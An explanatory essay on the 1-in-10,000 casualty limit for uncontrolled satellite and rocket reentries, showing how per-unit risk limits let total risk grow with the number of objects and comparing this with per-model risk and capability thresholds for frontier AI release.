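# Risk Limits per Launch and per AI Model: What the 1-in-10,000 Reentry Standard Shows About Cumulative Risk

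## What is the 1-in-10,000 reentry standard, and what is its counterpart in AI release?

Drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually lowers satellites and spent rocket stages in low orbits until they fall back to Earth, which engineers call reentry. Many small objects burn up on the way down, but large ones often do not burn completely. According to *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022), 20 to 40 per cent of the mass of an abandoned rocket stage survives. In a controlled reentry, the operator fires an engine so that the debris lands at a chosen time and place, usually in an empty stretch of ocean. In an uncontrolled reentry, drag alone brings the object down, and the debris can land almost anywhere beneath the orbit.

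Several governments and space agencies allow an uncontrolled reentry if the danger to people on the ground is small enough. Their usual limit is a casualty expectation of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The casualty expectation is the average number of people one reentry would injure or kill, so 10,000 reentries at the limit would injure or kill one person on average. This is a per-unit limit, meaning it applies to each object separately. Byers and colleagues object that it doesn't account for the total risk as launches multiply. Companies that build advanced AI systems also judge their products one at a time before release, so a similar objection may apply to them.

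### The rule and its adopters

NASA's technical standard for its own missions, *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* (2021), contains the most detailed version of the rule. It requires the "risk of human casualty from surviving debris" to stay below 0.0001 when an object falls uncontrolled. NASA treats any fragment that lands with more than 15 joules of energy as able to injure someone. Fifteen joules is about the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from a metre and a half.

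A mission that exceeds the limit has other ways to comply. Its designers can replace titanium and steel parts, which tend to survive the heat, with aluminium ones, which tend to melt. Engineers call an object demisable if its design lets it burn up completely. The operator can also plan a controlled reentry. NASA then multiplies the chance that the engine burn fails by the casualty expectation of the uncontrolled fall that would follow, and the product must still be below 0.0001. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, the uncontrolled fall may have a casualty expectation of up to 0.001, ten times the ordinary limit.

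What NASA calls "risk" is a casualty expectation, the average number of people hurt, rather than the probability that someone is hurt. A one-in-a-million chance of injuring 100 people at once has the same casualty expectation as a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring one person. The International Organization for Standardization replaced "casualty risk" with "expected number of casualties per re-entry" in its own debris standard (ISO, 2023).

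The US government wrote the limit into its Orbital Debris Mitigation Standard Practices in 2001 and kept it in the 2019 revision. Pardini and Anselmo's *Casualty Risk Assessment of Uncontrolled Reentries* lists the European Space Agency (ESA), the Japanese space agency and France, which has put the limit into national law, among the other adopters. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of national space agencies and ESA, recommends the same figure in its guidelines, most recently in IADC (2025). The guidelines are not law, but ESA's *Space Environment Report* (2026) notes that they have served as a baseline for non-binding policies and national legislation since their first edition in 2002.

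No treaty sets the 1-in-10,000 limit. The 1972 Liability Convention requires a launching state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, and Byers and colleagues find no other binding treaty that covers falling rocket bodies. A state can therefore let a very heavy stage fall uncontrolled without breaking any international limit, as China did with the 20-tonne core stages of its Long March 5B rocket in 2021 and 2022. Countries that have adopted the limit sometimes waive it.

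### Where the number came from

The limit grew out of an effort to clean up orbit. Dead satellites and rocket stages can collide and break into more debris, so under international guidelines, operators should clear them out of low orbits within 25 years, and reentry is the usual way to do it. A 2011 report from the US National Academies described removing derelict objects as transferring risk from space to the ground. The limit sets how much of that risk is acceptable.

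A 1995 NASA policy limited the worldwide casualty risk from a single uncontrolled reentry to 1 in 10,000. NASA (1995) published the accompanying methods in a safety standard, *Guidelines and Assessments for Limiting Orbital Debris*. Under that standard, projects showed compliance through the casualty area, which is the total ground area within which surviving debris from one object would hit a person. *The New NASA Orbital Debris Mitigation Procedural Requirements and Standards* describes how the 2007 replacement required projects to calculate the risk itself. As the population grows, a fixed limit on casualty risk allows less and less debris, while a fixed limit on casualty area stays equally strict.

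The reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000 are harder to find. The rationale section of NASA's current standard is mostly a history of who adopted the figure and when. It also says the figure is consistent with the risk that US test ranges accept for the general public from any single mission, but that does little to explain a choice made in 1995, because the range standard it cites dates from 2020. An earlier Air Force rulebook, which the National Academies examined in a study of launch-range safety, set the collective limit at 30 in a million, about three times stricter.

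The reentry limit may partly reflect a wider aim. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, reported in 2003 that the US government had sought to keep public risk from space flight comparable to the risk from aircraft. However, the range commanders' figure it cited was a one-in-a-million chance of death for a member of the public, whereas the reentry limit covers the combined risk to everyone on Earth. Pardini and Anselmo write that public safety in spaceflight has always centred on this collective risk, and they link the strong concern for safety to the global nature of space activities and their media impact. Spread evenly over eight billion people, 0.0001 expected casualties comes to about one chance in 80 trillion for each person.

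One later justification does consider the total risk from all missions. In 2014 the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety proposed a limit of 0.0001 for each launch or reentry mission, arguing that this equates to about one casualty in 50 years for space operations worldwide. It put the resulting yearly risk at a third of what conventional aviation imposes on people on the ground. One casualty in 50 years corresponds to 200 missions a year, each exactly at the limit, so more missions at that limit would mean more expected casualties.

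Byers and colleagues call the 1-in-10,000 limit "entirely arbitrary". That description is harsh, since the figure has some precedent in range safety, but NASA's account gives no sign that anyone in 1995 set the limit by dividing a tolerable total yearly risk by the expected number of reentries.

### The calculation for one object

Nobody can predict where an uncontrolled object will land, but its orbit narrows the possibilities. The orbit's inclination, which is its angle to the equator, determines how far north and south the object travels. A satellite with an inclination of 20 degrees passes only over places between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south.

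Analysts first work out what share of its time the object spends over each latitude. For an orbit directly above the equator, the equator has all of the weight. For most other orbits the weight is greatest near the northern and southern extremes, where the object's path runs nearly parallel to the equator before it turns back. The shares add up to one. The analysts multiply each share by the population density at that latitude, oceans and deserts included, and sum the results. This yields the expected casualties per square metre of casualty area. In symbols,

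casualty expectation = casualty area × Σ (share of time over a latitude × population density at that latitude).

*The risk on the ground and in the airspace* (Pardini and Anselmo, 2026) shows that, for the same amount of debris, the danger is greatest at an orbital inclination of about 35 degrees, because an object in such an orbit spends much of its time above densely populated latitudes.

The casualty area depends on which fragments survive the heat of reentry. For each fragment, NASA takes the square root of its average cross-section in square metres, adds 0.6 and squares the result. The 0.6 allows for the size of a person, who covers an average of 0.36 square metres seen from above. NASA adds up the results for all fragments that land with more than 15 joules of energy. A single fragment with a cross-section of 1 square metre has a casualty area of 2.56 square metres. If the same cross-section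 arrives as 25 pieces of 0.04 square metres, each piece counts for 0.64 and the total is 16. The number of pieces therefore matters more than their size, and NASA advises designers to pack parts that are bound to survive, such as batteries, into a single box. Byers and colleagues point out that a cloud of fragments the size of golf balls has a larger casualty area than one large piece, although the large piece could destroy an apartment block.

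In the data from Byers and colleagues, more than 1,500 rocket bodies came down between May 1992 and May 2022. They count a reentry as uncontrolled if it happened at least a week after launch, which was true of a little over 70 per cent, or about 1,050 bodies. Together these produced 0.015 expected casualties per square metre of casualty area. The average per body is 0.0000143 per square metre, equivalent to a population density of about 14 people per square kilometre. Rocket bodies often have a casualty area of 10 square metres or more. At 10 square metres, an average body produces 0.000143 expected casualties, or 1.4 in 10,000, which is just over the limit. To comply, it would need a casualty area below about 7 square metres.

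Two spacecraft show how far results can fall on either side of the 1-in-10,000 limit. In 2020, Ailor, an engineer at The Aerospace Corporation, described an earlier NASA assessment of the first Iridium satellites, which provided a telephone service and weighed 560 kilograms each. NASA expected six items from each satellite to reach the ground. According to a 2008 NASA handbook, the primary mirror of the much larger Hubble Space Telescope would never get hot enough to melt during reentry.

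| Object | Casualty area (m²) | Casualty expectation | Compared with the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Iridium satellite | 6.1 | 0.000054 | about half | Ailor |
| Average uncontrolled rocket body, 1992–2022 | 10 (assumed) | 0.000143 | 1.4 times | Byers and colleagues |
| Hubble Space Telescope | 146 | about 0.0029 (1 in 340) | 29 times | NASA |

These figures are approximate. Detailed breakup studies exist for only a few dozen objects, so for the rest analysts estimate the casualty area from mass alone. Pardini and Anselmo compare four formulas for this, which give between 10 and 16 square metres for a one-tonne object, and they expect their overall casualty estimates to be uncertain by a factor of two or three. NASA also makes cruder assumptions. It treats everyone on Earth as standing in the open, which overstates the danger, and leaves out bouncing debris and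 collapsing buildings, which understates it. It corrects for neither, partly because the errors run in opposite directions. The first step is also an approximation, because objects do not come down evenly along their orbits. *Effect of Latitude Bias in Entry Angle on Ground Casualty Risk* builds on work by Bacon and Matney that found a marked bias towards some latitudes.

With errors this large, nobody can reliably tell an object with a risk of 1.4 in 10,000 from one with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, but the rule does give every project a fixed procedure to follow. NASA's projects may start with a simple program that tends to overestimate the danger. If the object fails there, specialists run a more detailed simulation, which it can still pass.

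Population growth makes the test harder to pass each year, even for an unchanged spacecraft. The largest permitted casualty area is 0.0001 divided by the expected casualties per square metre, which rise with the population. Ailor assumes growth of 1.099 per cent a year and finds that the same Iridium satellite would have a casualty expectation of 0.000051 if it fell in 1995 and 0.000075 if it fell in 2030. The permitted casualty area for an object in that orbit therefore shrinks from about 12 square metres to about 8. Byers and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nearly all rocket bodies would need controlled reentries within a decade to stay under the limit, unless their casualty areas fell drastically. They also warn that a stage left in orbit for many years can meet the limit on the day of launch and exceed it by the time it comes down.

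So the rule accounts for changes in the number of people below, but not in the number of other objects falling.

### The counterpart in AI release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before releasing one, its developer runs tests and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The possible harms include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. As with reentries, the decision usually covers one model at a time.

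The closest equivalent to the reentry limit would be a risk threshold, a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Such limits are common in other dangerous industries. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. They also cite the UK nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. They suggest that an AI threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

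AI developers have seldom worked this way. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Those that had set thresholds for release had set capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do certain things. For example, a developer might have to add protections before going ahead if tests show that its model can guide an untrained person through producing a known pathogen.

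The preference for capability thresholds is practical, because a developer can test what a model does far more reliably than it can estimate how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as better in principle but consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide a release. They recommend combining the two. A company would first state how much risk it accepts, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and from these work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high. That level would serve as the capability threshold in day-to-day decisions. Risk estimates would inform the decision but not determine it.

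NASA's first standard similarly used casualty area, a property of the spacecraft, to stand in for a danger that also depends on the world outside, just as a capability threshold uses a property of the model. NASA could later calculate casualties directly because it knew roughly how many people live at each latitude. AI developers have no comparable data on how many people will try to misuse a model, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Because a capability threshold leaves out these quantities, it does not automatically tighten when a model gains users, whereas the reentry limit tightens as the population grows.

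AI assessments also use marginal risk, a measure that reentry rules do not need. It is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the world without AI or the world with competitors' models. In a hypothetical example from Koessler and colleagues, a company might accept a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon as a result of deploying a system. By coincidence, 0.01 per cent is also 1 in 10,000, though the harm could be vastly greater than one injury. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1 per cent before any AI model existed, competitors' models have raised it to 1.5 per cent, and a new model would raise it to 1.6 per cent. The new model would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk in the world with competitors' models, but all the models together would add 0.6 points to the risk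 in the world without AI.

A satellite can meet the 1-in-10,000 limit regardless of how many others fall that year, and an AI model can stay below a capability threshold regardless of how many other models are already in use. Because both tests assess each unit separately, passing them may not keep the total risk acceptable as the number of satellites or models grows.

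## How do many small risks add up to a large one?

The casualty expectation of a group of objects is the sum of its members' casualty expectations. *The Kinetic casualty risk of uncontrolled re-entries* (Pardini and Anselmo, 2022) gives the example of 100 satellites that fall in one year, each with a casualty expectation of 0.00001. Each satellite's risk is a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 limit, but together they total 0.001, ten times the limit. That total matches or exceeds the risk from NASA's UARS satellite or the Chinese space station Tiangong-1, whose uncontrolled falls drew worldwide attention.

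Cumulative risk became a practical concern in 2000, when Iridium's possible bankruptcy led to plans to bring down its whole satellite fleet in a fairly short time. The casualty expectation for one Iridium satellite is only about half the limit, but Ailor, in *Hazards of Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations*, puts the total for all 74 at 1 in 249, or 40 times the limit. The US government worried about its liability, and the Department of Defense took action that averted the bankruptcy.

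In symbols, for n units with casualty expectations E₁, E₂ and so on,

total casualty expectation = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ,

which is n × E if every unit has the same casualty expectation E. The units need not be independent for this to hold. Suppose 1,000 units each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring one person. If their failures are unrelated, they injure 0.1 people on average. If one shared fault makes either all 1,000 units fail or none, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 injuries, and the average is again 0.1.

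Regulators already add risks in this way within a single flight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also licenses commercial space launches, and its 2016 rule combines the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast into a single casualty expectation for each launch. The rule does not add risks across launches.

### The chance that anyone is hurt

A sum of expectations is not the probability that somebody gets hurt, although the two are close when both are small. Let p be the probability that one unit causes a harmful event. The probability that it causes none is 1 − p. If the units are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n units cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one harmful event:

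probability of at least one harmful event = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

Here e is about 2.718, and the approximation is good when p is small. The results for p = 1 in 10,000 are as follows.

| Number of units | Expected harmful events (np) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |

With 10,000 units, the average number of harmful events is one, but the actual number can vary. The chance is about 37 per cent for no events, 37 per cent for exactly one, and 26 per cent for two or more. The cases with two or more events bring the average up to one.

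Both groups of researchers who have estimated past reentry risk convert expected casualties into the chance that at least one person was hurt. For example, Byers and colleagues convert 0.15 expected casualties from three decades of falling rocket bodies into a chance of about 14 per cent.

Unlike the sum, the formula holds only if the risks are independent. In the shared-fault example, the chance of any harm is 1 in 10,000, not 9.5 per cent, even though the expected number of casualties is the same. The sum is still an upper bound, because the probability that someone gets hurt can't exceed the expected number of casualties, however the units are connected.

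### What growth does to a fixed limit

Suppose that 1,000 objects fall in the first year, each with a casualty expectation at the limit, and that the yearly number doubles every two years. After ten years it has doubled five times, to 32,000. Suppose also that the reentries are independent and that each can injure at most one person. The last column of the table shows the per-unit limit that would have kept expected casualties at their starting value of 0.1 a year.

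| Years after the start | Units per year | Expected casualties per year | Chance of at least one that year | Per-unit limit for a constant total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 1.6 | 80% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 3.2 | 96% | 1 in 320,000 |

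The yearly harm in this example grows 32-fold, even though every object complies with the rule and nobody has relaxed it. Experience would give little warning. If the growth is smooth, there is a 64 per cent chance that the first three years pass without a casualty. More than half of the casualties expected over the following decade occur in the last two years of that decade.

The last column follows from a simple division. If R is the most harm that a society will accept in a year and n is the number of units, the units together stay within R only if their average casualty expectation is no more than R/n. A uniform per-unit limit must therefore be

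per-unit limit = R/n,

and it has to fall as n rises. Twice as many units need a limit half as high. Such a limit on the total, shared among the units, is a risk budget.

The rule also works in reverse, to show what total a given limit assumes. The space-safety association's one casualty in 50 years equals 0.02 a year, which 200 missions a year at the limit would reach. To keep the same total, the limit would have to be 0.00005 with 400 missions and 0.00001 with 2,000. Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, presented the association's proposal and defended the limit by comparing it with aviation. An average airliner flight produced about 0.000001 expected casualties on the ground between 1984 and 2003, so a launch at the limit poses as much risk to people on the ground as 100 airliner flights. That comparison helps in judging a single launch,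 but the total risk also depends on the number of launches.

Aircraft designers have divided a total in this way. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the industry started from an estimate that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and set a goal of less than one. It then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives one in a billion per flight-hour for each condition, the figure in the US aviation rule. This divides the risk among the systems within one aircraft but doesn't account for the size of the world's fleet, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, the same limit permits twice as many accidents.

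Unlike a fixed limit, a limit of R/n requires the regulator to know n in advance, which is difficult in a growing industry. If it forecasts 1,000 reentries and 2,000 occur, the total risk is twice what it intended, and tightening the limit later may penalise operators who have already built their spacecraft. Each operator's allowance would also depend on its competitors' plans.

The total risk allowed also depends on how a unit is defined. Wilde recommends a separate allowance of 0.0001 for the launch and for each stage or spacecraft that returns from orbit. A launch whose upper stage and satellite both fall back later could use three allowances, for a total of 0.0003.

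### What an average leaves out

Two activities with the same expected harm can differ greatly in how likely they are to kill anyone. Suppose activity A has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, while activity B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100. Each is expected to kill 0.1 people a year. Over ten years, A has a 65 per cent chance of killing someone, and B has a 1 per cent chance.

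Regulators in some fields therefore use F-N curves, which plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). Some points on the curves for A and B are:

| Deaths (N) | A: yearly frequency of N or more deaths | B: yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the frequencies on an F-N curve for every whole number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year. For A, the sum is 0.1 counted once, and for B it is 0.001 counted 100 times, so both total 0.1. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) likewise describes the area under a "risk profile", which plots the probability of N or more casualties from a flight, as equal to the casualty expectation. An F-N curve therefore gives the average, but the average isn't enough to reconstruct the curve.

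In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Activity B exceeds that limit five times over, while A cannot exceed it. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. HSE applies it to everything one company runs within a site boundary, so a company can't gain extra allowances by dividing a site into smaller plants.

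A limit on an F-N diagram can be a line instead of a single point. The simplest line allows an accident with ten times as many deaths if it is ten times rarer. A steeper line requires it to be more than ten times rarer. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, imagines a company that could survive an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 10 years, but one with at least 100 deaths only once in 300 years, which is 30 times rarer.

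Lewis, a risk consultant, also applies the R/n rule to the whole line. If the company has 30 facilities and divides the risk equally, each is allowed an accident with at least 10 deaths at most once in 300 years, and one with at least 100 deaths at most once in 9,000 years. The company could give larger facilities a larger share of the risk because they produce more value, but Lewis warns that managers could misuse this to keep a dangerous facility within its limit.

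Lewis finds F-N curves hard for non-specialists to read, and regulators' upper limits on them differ by a factor of more than 100. Still, Koessler and colleagues note that, at least for deaths, regulations seem to use limits with several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than limits on a single expected value. The 1-in-10,000 standard for uncontrolled reentries limits a single expected value.

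Byers and colleagues object to the reentry limit partly for this reason. The usual calculation counts people on the ground but not those in aircraft, where one piece of debris could cause tens or hundreds of casualties. Ailor estimated the risk from a hypothetical set of large constellations in 2030, from which about 2,400 satellites would fall each year. Expected casualties on the ground, counting both injuries and deaths, would be 0.25 a year. Debris would hit an aircraft only about once in 500 years, but expected casualties in aircraft would be 0.6 a year, more than twice the figure for the ground. These estimates are rough because Ailor had few observations of debris.

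Expected casualties can't be converted directly to a probability when a single accident would hurt many people. For 0.6 expected casualties a year, the formula 1 − e^(−0.6) gives a 45 per cent chance each year that someone in an aircraft gets hurt. In Ailor's estimate, the chance is only 0.2 per cent, because the casualties would come in groups of about 300. To find the chance of at least one accident, analysts have to use the expected number of accidents in the formula.

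For licensed launches and reentries, the FAA adds a test that doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. An operator can pass by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas not cleared of people. Otherwise, the operator needs a way to abort the flight or a long record of reliability. Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would injure ten people. It adds only 0.00001 to the expected casualties, a tenth of the collective limit, but ten casualties is 10,000 times the limit in the added test.

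The FAA compares the 0.001 launch limit with accidents involving small aircraft. Of 12,644 fatal accidents in the United States between 1982 and 2019, 117 killed someone on the ground. The average was about 0.01 ground deaths per accident, ten times the launch limit.

### Risk to everyone and risk to one person

US rules limit both casualty expectation, which measures the collective risk to everyone exposed, and individual risk, which is the chance that one particular person gets hurt. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, which covers launch and reentry, allows each flight at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public and at most a one-in-a-million chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty.

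Collective risk is the sum of the individual risks. If 100 people near a launch site each face a one-in-a-million chance, the collective risk is 0.0001 and the launch just meets both limits. With 1,000 people at the same individual risk, the collective risk is 0.001, ten times the limit. If one person faces a 1-in-20,000 chance and nobody else is in danger, the collective risk is only 0.00005, but that person's risk is 50 times the individual limit. Wilde explains that the individual limit determines the minimum area around a launch that an operator must clear of people.

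The two measures lead to very different judgements about objects that can fall almost anywhere. In the growth example, 32,000 reentries a year would injure or kill 3.2 people on average. Spread evenly over eight billion people, that is a 1 in 2.5 billion chance per person each year. HSE regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as very low and generally asks for nothing beyond reasonable precautions. Even if every casualty died, each person's risk would be 1/2,500 of that level.

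The risk is spread unevenly. Byers and colleagues estimate that a rocket body is at least three times as likely to come down over the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as over those of Washington, Beijing or Moscow. But a risk of 1 in 2.5 billion is still tiny when tripled, so someone who cares only about individual risk has little reason to tighten the limit as reentries multiply. The case for tightening it depends on the total number of people hurt, whoever they are.

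HSE accepts in principle that a low average risk to each individual can add up to a total that society won't accept, as the reaction to a railway disaster may show. By its figures, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, or nearly 40 people a year in a population of about 57 million. Though the individual risk was below HSE's one-in-a-million level, HSE took enforcement action, especially against landlords who skipped safety checks.

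### Events that can happen only once

Adding up expected casualties works for reentry because one casualty doesn't prevent another. But a catastrophe that destroys civilisation can happen only once. If each of 32,000 units had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe, the sum would be 3.2 catastrophes, even though at most one could occur. The probability formula gives the meaningful answer, a 96 per cent chance that it happens.

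The formula follows from taking the units in order. The first unit causes the catastrophe with probability p. The second can cause it only if the first did not, so its contribution is p(1 − p). The third contributes p(1 − p)², and so on. Adding the contributions of all n units gives

p + p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² + … + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Later units are no safer than earlier ones, but each adds less to the total probability of catastrophe because there is a growing chance that the catastrophe has already happened. Analysts calculate the expected loss by multiplying this total probability by the size of the loss. Multiplying the loss by np, the number of units times the risk of each, would count the same destruction more than once.

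When the total risk is small, the sum of the individual risks is close to the true probability. With 1,000 units at 1 in 10,000 each, the sum is 10 per cent and the true probability is 9.5 per cent, so the R/n rule is still a good guide. To keep the total probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent, the limit per unit must be about 1 in 10,000 for 100 units and about 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 units. A hundred AI systems like the one in Koessler and colleagues' biological-weapon example, each adding 0.01 per cent, would raise the risk by about 1 per cent if each added its full share and their contributions were independent.

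A society can accept an average of 0.02 reentry casualties a year indefinitely, because the harm occurs at a steady rate and people can compensate the victims and correct the cause. But a 2 per cent yearly chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe becomes a near certainty over enough time. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within a century is 63 per cent. A constant yearly limit therefore cannot keep the long-run probability low, however strictly regulators enforce it. The yearly risk has to fall fast enough that the sum over all future years stays small. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, for example, the total probability never reaches 2 per cent.

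## How has reentry risk grown with the number of objects?

The yearly risk from uncontrolled reentries stayed fairly steady until about 2020, then rose quickly as companies began to launch satellites by the thousand. Pardini and Anselmo counted 2,355 uncontrolled reentries of satellites, rocket stages and large pieces of debris between 2010 and 2024, 1,632 of them in the last five years of that period. They estimate that the chance of at least one casualty on the ground was no more than about 2 per cent a year up to 2020 and between 5 and 10 per cent in 2024.

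### More objects, but smaller ones

Pardini and Anselmo calculated a casualty expectation for each object and added up the results for each year. They estimated the casualty areas from dry mass, which is the mass without fuel, and used each of their four formulas in turn. Their own is

casualty area = 0.05627 × mass^0.7563,

with the area in square metres and the mass in kilograms. It gives about 18 square metres for a two-tonne rocket stage and 3.8 for a 260-kilogram satellite. The stage is nearly eight times as heavy, but its casualty area is less than five times as large.

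Between 2019 and 2024, the number of uncontrolled reentries rose sevenfold, their total mass threefold and the chance of a ground casualty three- to fourfold. The average object in 2024 therefore carried only 43 to 57 per cent of the risk of the average object in 2019, mainly because it was smaller. Many of the additional objects were first-generation satellites from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which weighed 227 or 260 kilograms each. A regulator who tracked only the average risk per object would have seen it fall by about half while the total at least tripled. The average would have had to fall to a seventh of its 2019 level to keep the total steady.

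The four formulas differ most for these small satellites. For a 260-kilogram satellite, the formulas from Pardini and Anselmo and from a German simulation company each give a casualty area of just under 4 square metres. An older ESA formula gives 7.5, and a newer one gives zero, on the assumption that nothing dangerous survives from objects below about 370 kilograms. The chance of a casualty in 2024 is about 10 per cent with the older ESA formula and 5 to 7 per cent with the other three.

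Pardini and Anselmo also ran the calculation without objects under 300 kilograms, since manufacturers generally claim that these burn up completely. The casualty expectation for 2024 was still about three times its earlier level, so the recent growth doesn't depend on whether small satellites burn up. Uncontrolled reentries of objects heavier than a tonne also rose, from 36 a year in the 2010s to 60 a year in 2020–2024, even though operators brought down 53 per cent of rocket stages under control in 2024, compared with none in 2009.

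The danger to aircraft grew faster. Pardini and Anselmo put the chance that debris would hit an airliner in 2024 at between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 6,700, four to eight times the average for the 2010s. Airlines flew about as many flights in 2024 as in 2019, so most of the recent increase came from the debris. The paper also gives a casualty probability of 0.44 to 1.82 per cent for passengers, but this treats the 120 passengers assumed on each aircraft as if debris would hurt them one at a time. The chance that at least one passenger is hurt is no higher than the chance of a strike, which is at most about 0.015 per cent.

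### Three decades of rocket bodies

Byers and colleagues looked further back, but only at rocket bodies. They estimated a 14 per cent chance of at least one casualty in 30 years, assuming a casualty area of 10 square metres for every rocket body and a world population fixed at its 2005 level.

This works out at 0.005 expected casualties a year. Pardini and Anselmo's results imply up to 0.015 a year from rocket stages in 2010–2020, about three times as much. Part of the gap comes from the casualty area. The average stage in their data weighed about 1.7 tonnes, and their formula gives a stage of that mass a casualty area of about 15 square metres rather than 10.

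Byers and colleagues also estimated future risk in two ways. They first took the 651 rocket bodies in orbits that dip below 600 kilometres, most of which should fall in the coming decades. Together these give 0.01 expected casualties per square metre of casualty area, over no fixed period. They then assumed that the average reentry rate of the past 30 years would continue for another ten years while the population grew by 1 per cent a year, which gave 0.006 per square metre. If each body has a casualty area of 10 square metres, the chance of at least one casualty is about 10 per cent by the first method and 6 per cent by the second. The researchers summarise this as a risk on the order of 10 per cent over a decade. They consider it conservative because neither method allows for growth in launches, which had already reached a record 133 in 2021.

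Much of this risk falls on people at low latitudes. Many of the rocket bodies appear to come from launches to geosynchronous orbit, a high orbit near the equator that communications satellites often use, and the abandoned stages keep passing over the tropics until they fall. Buildings in poorer countries also tend to protect people less from falling debris. Byers and colleagues cite a NASA estimate that about 80 per cent of the world's people live unprotected or in light structures that would do little to stop it.

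### The FAA's projection for 2035

Rocket stages accounted for most of the reentry risk in the 2010s, but planned satellite constellations could change that. In 2020 the US Congress asked the FAA how its launch licensing could reduce the danger from falling satellites. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) relies on a study by The Aerospace Corporation, which projected 0.6 casualties a year on the ground by 2035.

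The study examined 12 large constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites. It assumed that all 12 would be complete in 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit, and that operators would replace each satellite at the end of its design life. A constellation of 1,000 satellites with five-year lives, for example, would drop 200 a year. Together, the 12 constellations would produce 9,818 reentries a year, all uncontrolled.

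For the casualty area, the study scaled up or down from NASA's assessment of the first Iridium satellites. Six square metres for 560 kilograms is 1.07 square metres per 100 kilograms, so a 286-kilogram Starlink satellite gets about 3 square metres. At an inclination of 53 degrees, each square metre corresponds to 0.000019 expected casualties in 2035. The result for one satellite is

3.06 × 0.000019 ≈ 0.000058,

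or a little over half the 1-in-10,000 limit. A regulator applying that limit would approve each of these satellites, yet the 9,818 reentries would together produce 0.61 expected casualties a year.

Some press reports described this as a 60 per cent chance that someone would be hurt. The FAA's own text makes the same mistake, calling it a 61 per cent chance of a death, although the figure is an average and counts injuries as well. With 0.6 expected casualties and independent reentries, the chance of at least one in a year is

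1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45%.

There would be a 33 per cent chance of exactly one casualty and a 12 per cent chance of two or more. The FAA also treats 0.072 expected casualties in 2021 as a 7 per cent chance of a casualty, but at such a low value the expected number and the probability are nearly equal.

Starlink satellites account for 0.53 of the 0.61 casualties projected per year, and the other constellations for about 0.08. The FAA accepted that the increase over current risk would be minimal if Starlink satellites burned up completely, and it recommended determining definitively whether they do.

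### Do Starlink satellites burn up?

SpaceX had already redesigned its satellites once, to burn up entirely, because of the total risk. According to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), each of the original satellites had a casualty risk of about 1 in 20,000, half the limit, and the FCC approved them on that basis. The chance of at least one casualty over a five-year replacement cycle was still 45 per cent, as expected for 12,000 satellites at that risk.

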